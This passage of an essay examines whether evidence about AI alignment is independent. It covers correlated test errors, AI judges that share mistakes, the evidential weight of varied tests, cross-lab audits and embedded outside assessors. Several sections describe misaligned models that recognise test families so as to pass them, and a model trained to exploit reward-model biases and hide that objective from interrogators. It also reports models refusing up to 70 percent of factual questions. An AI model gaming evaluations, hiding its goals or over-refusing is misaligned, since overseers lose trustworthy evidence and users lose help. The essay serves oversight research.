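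The network models do give public agencies some reason for caution in how they fund alignment research. An agency that judged teams by how much they published would tend to favour those with the most computing power and the best access to AI models, both of which developers often supply. The agency could give less weight to work that depended on this support, or choose among competent proposals by lottery. But neither policy would give outside researchers access to a developer's models.

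### When researchers follow the same AI advice

A community can also lose variety if its members rely on the same AI tools. Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin simulated this in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (August 2026). An epistemic monoculture is a community whose members all approach problems in much the same way.

In the model, 100 research teams each make 20 yes-or-no decisions about how to do their work. A team developing a drug, for example, might decide whether to use a particular prediction method and whether to involve patients in planning a trial. In the main simulations, the value of each decision depends on nine others, so a good choice for one team may be a bad choice for another. A typical team has the expertise to explore ten of the decisions by itself. In each round, a team either copies its most successful neighbour, tries changing one decision, or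 asks an AI system for advice, and it keeps a change only if its results improve.

The AI system can advise on the ten decisions that involve computation. In the basic version, it advises every team to copy the computational choices of whichever team is currently doing best. This advice reduced diversity by 25 percent on average over the course of the search. It improved the final results only when teams used the system moderately and the computational decisions depended little on the other decisions. When they were closely connected, the advice brought little benefit at best, and heavy use did harm.

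Uniform advice can lead teams to agree too early on a strategy that is good but not the best. It can also waste their time, because advice that ignores a team's other decisions often doesn't suit that team, and a team that asks for advice cannot explore in the same round. With AI advice, teams that could explore 15 decisions themselves often made faster progress at first but ended up with worse results than they would have reached without it. As in Zollman's networks, learning quickly from the same source reduced the community's chance of finding a better strategy.

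Fazelpour and colleagues tested two remedies. In the first, the system recommended the choices of a randomly selected team from the top tenth. This kept the benefits of AI advice even with heavy use when the computational decisions were independent of the other decisions, but it didn't help when they were closely connected, because the advice still wasn't tailored to each team's circumstances. In the second, the system recommended the single computational change that would most improve each team's own strategy. This helped under a much wider range of conditions, and at low rates of use it preserved diversity or even slightly increased it. Teams did better still when they focused their own exploration on decisions the AI could not help with.

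The personalised system has an unrealistic advantage because it has complete information about a team's strategy and the exact effect of each possible change. Fazelpour and colleagues also tried a version that sometimes made mistakes. It did slightly worse but followed the same pattern. They warn that real personalised advice could reinforce a researcher's existing biases, which their model cannot represent.

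The teams in this model also always know how good their strategies are, so bad advice can waste a round but cannot give them a false belief. Alignment researchers don't always know how good their methods are. If an AI system recommended the same tests to every laboratory and those tests missed some failures, the laboratories could see their scores rise without knowing that the advice had made their methods worse.

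## What makes evidence about alignment independent

Laboratories that draw their tests from the same source can run thousands of them and learn little more than they did from the first few. A new result adds its full weight as evidence only if the cause of an error in the earlier results would not also make the new one wrong. Having different employers doesn't guarantee this, because two teams who never speak to each other may still download the same scenarios, score the transcripts with the same AI judge and access the model through the same public interface.

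A standard formula in statistics gives the cost of shared error. Suppose n testers each estimate how often a model misbehaves, with errors of similar size, and let ρ be the correlation between any two testers' errors, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. If ρ is .5, ten testers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand testers are worth just under two. Ten more testers would raise the figure from 1.8 to 1.9, while halving the correlation would raise it to 3.1.

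### Five families of tests

If a bad model has an even chance of recognising a whole family of tests, passing any number of tests in that family favours "good" over "bad" by at most 2 to 1. A developer might try to raise this limit by using several families, such as chats, programming tasks, simulated offices, long agentic tasks and tests of how the model treats other AI systems.

Suppose there are five families of tests, and a bad model recognises each family with probability .5. It passes every test in a family it recognises and fails at least one in a family it doesn't, because each family contains many tests. A good model passes every test. How strongly a perfect record supports the model being good then depends on whether recognising one family makes a bad model more likely to recognise the others.

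If a bad model recognises each family independently of the others, it passes all five with probability .5^5, or 1 in 32. A perfect record then favours "good" by 32 to 1, and a reader who started at even odds becomes 97 percent sure that the model is good. But all five families may share a cue, such as the style of the AI-written documents in every scenario. In that case the model recognises all the families or none, and a perfect record favours "good" by only 2 to 1, the same as passing one family.

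The developer may not know which of these is the case. If there is a 20 percent chance that all five families share one cue, which a bad model notices half the time, its chance of a perfect record is

.2 × .5 + .8 × .5^5 = .125

The record now favours "good" by 8 to 1, so a one-in-five chance of a shared cue has cut the odds by three-quarters. If a bad model always noticed the cue, the odds would be about 4.4 to 1. These calculations extend the earlier formula for a run of passes and do not come from a published paper. The table gives the odds in favour of "good" for other cases in which a bad model notices the shared cue half the time.

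| Families passed | No shared cue | 5% chance of a shared cue | 20% chance | Certain to share a cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.3 | 2 |
| 5 | 32 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 39 | 9.9 | 2 |
| Limit | None | 40 | 10 | 2 |

With a 20 percent chance of a shared cue, doubling the number of families from five to ten raises the odds only from 8 to 9.9. Studying the original five closely enough to cut that chance to 5 percent would raise the odds to 18.

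Evaluations may share a cue other than a sign that they are tests. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the rate substantially, and a correct purpose moved it in the opposite direction from a wrong one. Scenarios from several teams could therefore share an error if models misread their purpose in the same way. All six models did worse in the evaluations than in real use, so shared errors can also produce false alarms.

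A developer can vary its evidence without outside help. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which someone tries to make the model misbehave. Each has weaknesses, and if those weaknesses differ, one approach can catch failures that another misses. But the same company still chooses all three and decides what counts as a failure.

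### When varied evidence is weaker

What philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis holds that, other things being equal, results from independent lines of investigation support a hypothesis more than repetitions of similar studies do. The usual argument is that repeating a study repeats its flaws, whereas different studies would each have to go wrong separately to agree on something false.

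In 2003 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that the thesis that more varied evidence gives stronger support can fail when sources may be unreliable. In their model, a reliable instrument reports the truth and an unreliable one reports at random, but nobody knows which kind they have. Suppose an instrument has a 20 percent chance of being reliable, and an unreliable one reports "positive" 20 percent of the time whatever the truth. In a simplified version where the instruments test the hypothesis directly, two positive reports favour the hypothesis by 5.1 to 1 if they come from different instruments and by 7.3 to 1 if they come from the same one.

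Repeating the test with one instrument supports the hypothesis more strongly here than using a second instrument, because repeated positive reports are also evidence that the instrument is reliable. An unreliable instrument would give two positive reports in a row only 4 percent of the time. For someone who starts at even odds on the hypothesis, two positive reports from one instrument raise the probability that it is reliable from 20 to 76 percent. One positive report from each of two instruments raises the probability for each only to 46 percent.

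This result depends on unreliable instruments being random. Claveau (2013) treated them as systematically biased instead, so that an unreliable instrument always gives the same report. If it has a 20 percent chance of being stuck on "positive", a second report from the same instrument adds nothing, and the evidence stays at 2.3 to 1. A second instrument raises it to 5.1 to 1 as before, so varied evidence is again stronger. A family of tests that a bad model recognises is much more like a stuck instrument than a random one, because the model passes every time.

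Claveau then treated independence as a matter of degree and found that greater independence did not always mean stronger support. Landes (2020) argued in *The variety of evidence thesis and its independence of degrees of independence* that Claveau's measure of partial independence was inconsistent, and that the counter-examples disappeared under a better measure. But Claveau and Grenier found further exceptions, some of which occur no matter how likely the sources are to be reliable. They concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

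Real instruments are rarely perfect, random or fixed on one answer. In *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference*, Osimani and Landes (2023) model reliable instruments as making chance errors and unreliable ones as biased towards one answer. The thesis still failed, but under fewer conditions than in the earlier models. It held in most realistic cases, where biased instruments are very biased. Whether it failed depended on how often each kind of instrument gave false positives compared with true ones.

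Passing two alignment tests is stronger evidence that a model is good when the tests' designs are independent. Suppose a good model passes every test, while a bad model always passes tests of a flawed design and passes those of a sound design 20 percent of the time. If half of all designs are flawed, a bad model's chance of passing two tests of the same design is .5 × 1 + .5 × .04, or 52 percent. Its chance of passing two tests with independent designs is .6 × .6, or 36 percent. Two passes therefore favour "good" by 1.9 to 1 when the tests share a design and by 2.8 to 1 when their designs are independent.

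Other numbers would change the size of this advantage but could not reverse it, because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the original numbers' average. The exceptions can return only if good models sometimes fail too, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that they can. The comparison also assumes that the second design is as likely to be sound as the first. Running a careful test twice may provide stronger evidence than following it with a careless one.

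### AI judges that make the same mistakes

People can't read every transcript that a large alignment audit produces, so developers have AI models score them. Different companies' models often make the same mistakes, so a judge from another company may not provide an independent opinion.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often pairs of models choose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It considers only questions that both models got wrong, since two accurate models often agree just by being right. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the HuggingFace leaderboard, the average was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random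 choices.

Models shared more errors if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for company and architecture. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

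Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are plausible to everybody and a mistake in the answer key makes every good model "wrong" in the same way. Accurate models miss few ordinary questions, so such cases could make up a larger share of their errors and exaggerate the trend. Still, a judge that finds a wrong answer plausible will accept it from another model.

Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly and a judge 80 percent, and the model misses every question the judge misses. If they give the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions both miss, a judge that grades against its own answers will score the model at 72 percent. In practice, Kim and colleagues found that each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

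Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two unrelated models with the same accuracies would agree. Two unrelated models that are each right 90 percent of the time would agree on at least 81 percent of questions, so the measure counts only agreement beyond chance.

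Nine models judged 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without an answer key. The more a model resembled the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of .84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because models that resemble a good judge also tend to be more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was between .35 and .65, depending on the judge. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model above a larger Llama model, marking them correct 71 and 67 percent of the time. On the multiple-choice version, where the answers were known, the Llama model did better, scoring 51 percent to the Qwen model's 41 percent.

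Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. Both studies tested models that have since been replaced, on questions with definite answers, so they don't measure how often today's judges miss the same misbehaviour. But they show that a judge's independence needs measuring, and Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pair of judge and model against known answers. For an alignment audit, this would mean having people read a sample of the transcripts, including some that the judge labelled harmless.

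### What a checker can see

Checkers with different judges and scenarios may still make the same error if they can study a model only through its answers. In 2025 Anthropic researchers had four human teams investigate a model with a hidden objective. The researchers had trained it to exploit the biases of a reward model, a second AI system that scores answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar model, built later from Llama 3.3 70B, whose files are public.

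The researchers first trained the model on invented documents that described 52 biases, such as a preference for answers that recommend films or use needless decimal places. They then rewarded it for answers that exploited these biases. At this stage, an automated interrogator could get the model to reveal its objective. Finally, they trained it on the interrogator's successful attempts, so that it learned to keep the objective hidden. In 100 further runs, the model almost never revealed its objective, even when the interrogator already knew it or could write the beginning of the model's reply.

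Two less direct methods also failed. The researchers had the model write the user's side of a conversation, and they had it complete a description of an assistant that behaved strangely. With the original model, the first method had revealed information about the biases in 1.2 percent of samples and the second in 11.4 percent. With the new model, almost no samples revealed any. Ten outside groups that used only such methods would probably all have reported no problems, and for the same reason.

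The researchers also looked inside the model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into many distinct features, and examined the 20 most active ones. One feature was active when the model added needless decimals, recommended films or urged users to vote, and also when it read the invented documents about the biases. This suggests that internal access can provide evidence with different weaknesses from those of conversation.

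It is a suggestion rather than a successful audit, because the researchers knew what they were looking for. The feature also responded to ordinary technical text in the original Llama model. Sheshadri and colleagues did not repeat the exercise with human teams and say they are unsure whether finding this feature would have helped such a team discover the objective.

### When rivals test each other's models

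In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models and published the results in August. A developer may have trained its model, deliberately or not, on scenarios that resemble its own tests, but it is less likely to have trained it on scenarios that resemble a rival's unpublished tests. Each company also has a commercial reason to find the other's failures, although both benefit if the public trusts AI.

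Anthropic's tests covered abuse, flattery of users, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. In its own tests, OpenAI (2025) had found similar strengths in its reasoning models. This agreement is better evidence than another round of OpenAI's tests would have been, because a second team chose the scenarios.

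OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 gave mixed results. The Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards). On factual questions, they made relatively few false claims but refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. In tests for scheming, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates overall, and Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned before answering.

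One of these tests shows how a test can favour a model it wasn't designed for. OpenAI had asked people to find conversations that led particular models to break their instructions, then replayed those conversations to other models. Claude did better than o3, but OpenAI had built the test to probe its own models, so Claude may have had weaknesses that nobody had looked for. The comparison would have been fairer if people had spent as long attacking Claude as they had spent attacking OpenAI's models.

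The two companies also used some of the same kinds of tools and access. OpenAI tested the Claude models through a public interface, with some safeguards relaxed by Anthropic, so it could not look inside the models or test unreleased versions. Automated graders scored some of the answers and made mistakes. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models matched o3 only after OpenAI accounted for grading errors. If the companies' graders shared such errors, the two reports could agree because of them.

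The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* suggests that the companies considered another exchange in 2026. An exchange that included unreleased models would cover more of the period in which failures arise. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

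### Outside assessors at OpenAI

After that incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published the terms of its review of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Its staff have six weeks from early December to judge how well those evaluations detect behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. They can study at least one unreleased model, read models' unedited reasoning, examine many transcripts from past training and tests, and use some of their own tools and evaluations. This access gives them ways to find errors that nobody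 could find through a public interface.

OpenAI still controls much of what Transluce sees. It selects the evaluations that Transluce may review, approves the staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. If OpenAI offered only its better evaluations, Transluce could assess each one correctly and still get too good an impression of the whole set. Transluce can reduce this problem because it may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A careful reader would see from those refusals, as from a list of unpublished studies, that some evidence was missing.

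Transluce's funding is more independent of OpenAI than its access is. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing, equipment and workspace. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The public could therefore see a more favourable selection of the findings than the committee does, even if neither organisation intends it.

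Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). They will look for this during training, evaluations and OpenAI's internal use of its models, and ask whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it. Apollo has worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, including the one on anti-scheming training. That experience should help Apollo find problems, but it also makes the two organisations more likely to share assumptions about where to look.

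Critics say that OpenAI has not kept its promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Employees can tell an assessor about problems the assessor would not have thought to look for. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

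Transluce says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed its pilot. Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. An inconclusive report would be more useful than a clean one if readers understood that the assessors had been unable to look, but a company could still present it as clean.

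Outside evaluators may also share errors with one another. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have been criticized for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Evaluators from one community may worry about the same dangers and overlook the same ones. Their agreement therefore deserves less weight than agreement among people with different backgrounds, although such ties don't show that any result is wrong.

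Government testers have different funding and duties from developers. The UK government's test of Mythos 5, for example, found a problem that Anthropic's launch announcement did not convey. But a government tester that receives a model from its developer still depends on that developer for access.

In its report on the 2025 exchange, OpenAI suggested that standard tools would make such tests easier to run, and named the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, as bodies that could help. Standard tools also make results easier to compare, but any flaw in them affects everyone who uses them. A government body could therefore add more independence by keeping some tests of its own.

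### Audits under Illinois law

Illinois became the first US state to require independent safety audits of advanced AI developers when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits start a year later.

From 1 January 2028, a developer that earned more than $500 million in the previous year must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance annually. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that California and New York have no such requirement. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

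Cooley (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. But the audit covers only compliance with the developer's own safety framework, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. An auditor could therefore find out whether a developer skipped tests or left out results that it had committed to in its framework.

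A compliance audit helps much less when the test itself is biased. An honest auditor could confirm that a developer ran every promised test and reported the results accurately, even if bad models passed because they recognised the tests. To find the error, the auditor would have to design different tests or study the model in another way, and checking compliance with the developer's framework may not require either.

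The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. But the developer chooses the auditor. If companies preferred auditors whose methods rarely found problems, industrial selection could make those methods standard. A regulator could prevent this by assigning auditors itself or choosing them at random from a list of qualified ones.
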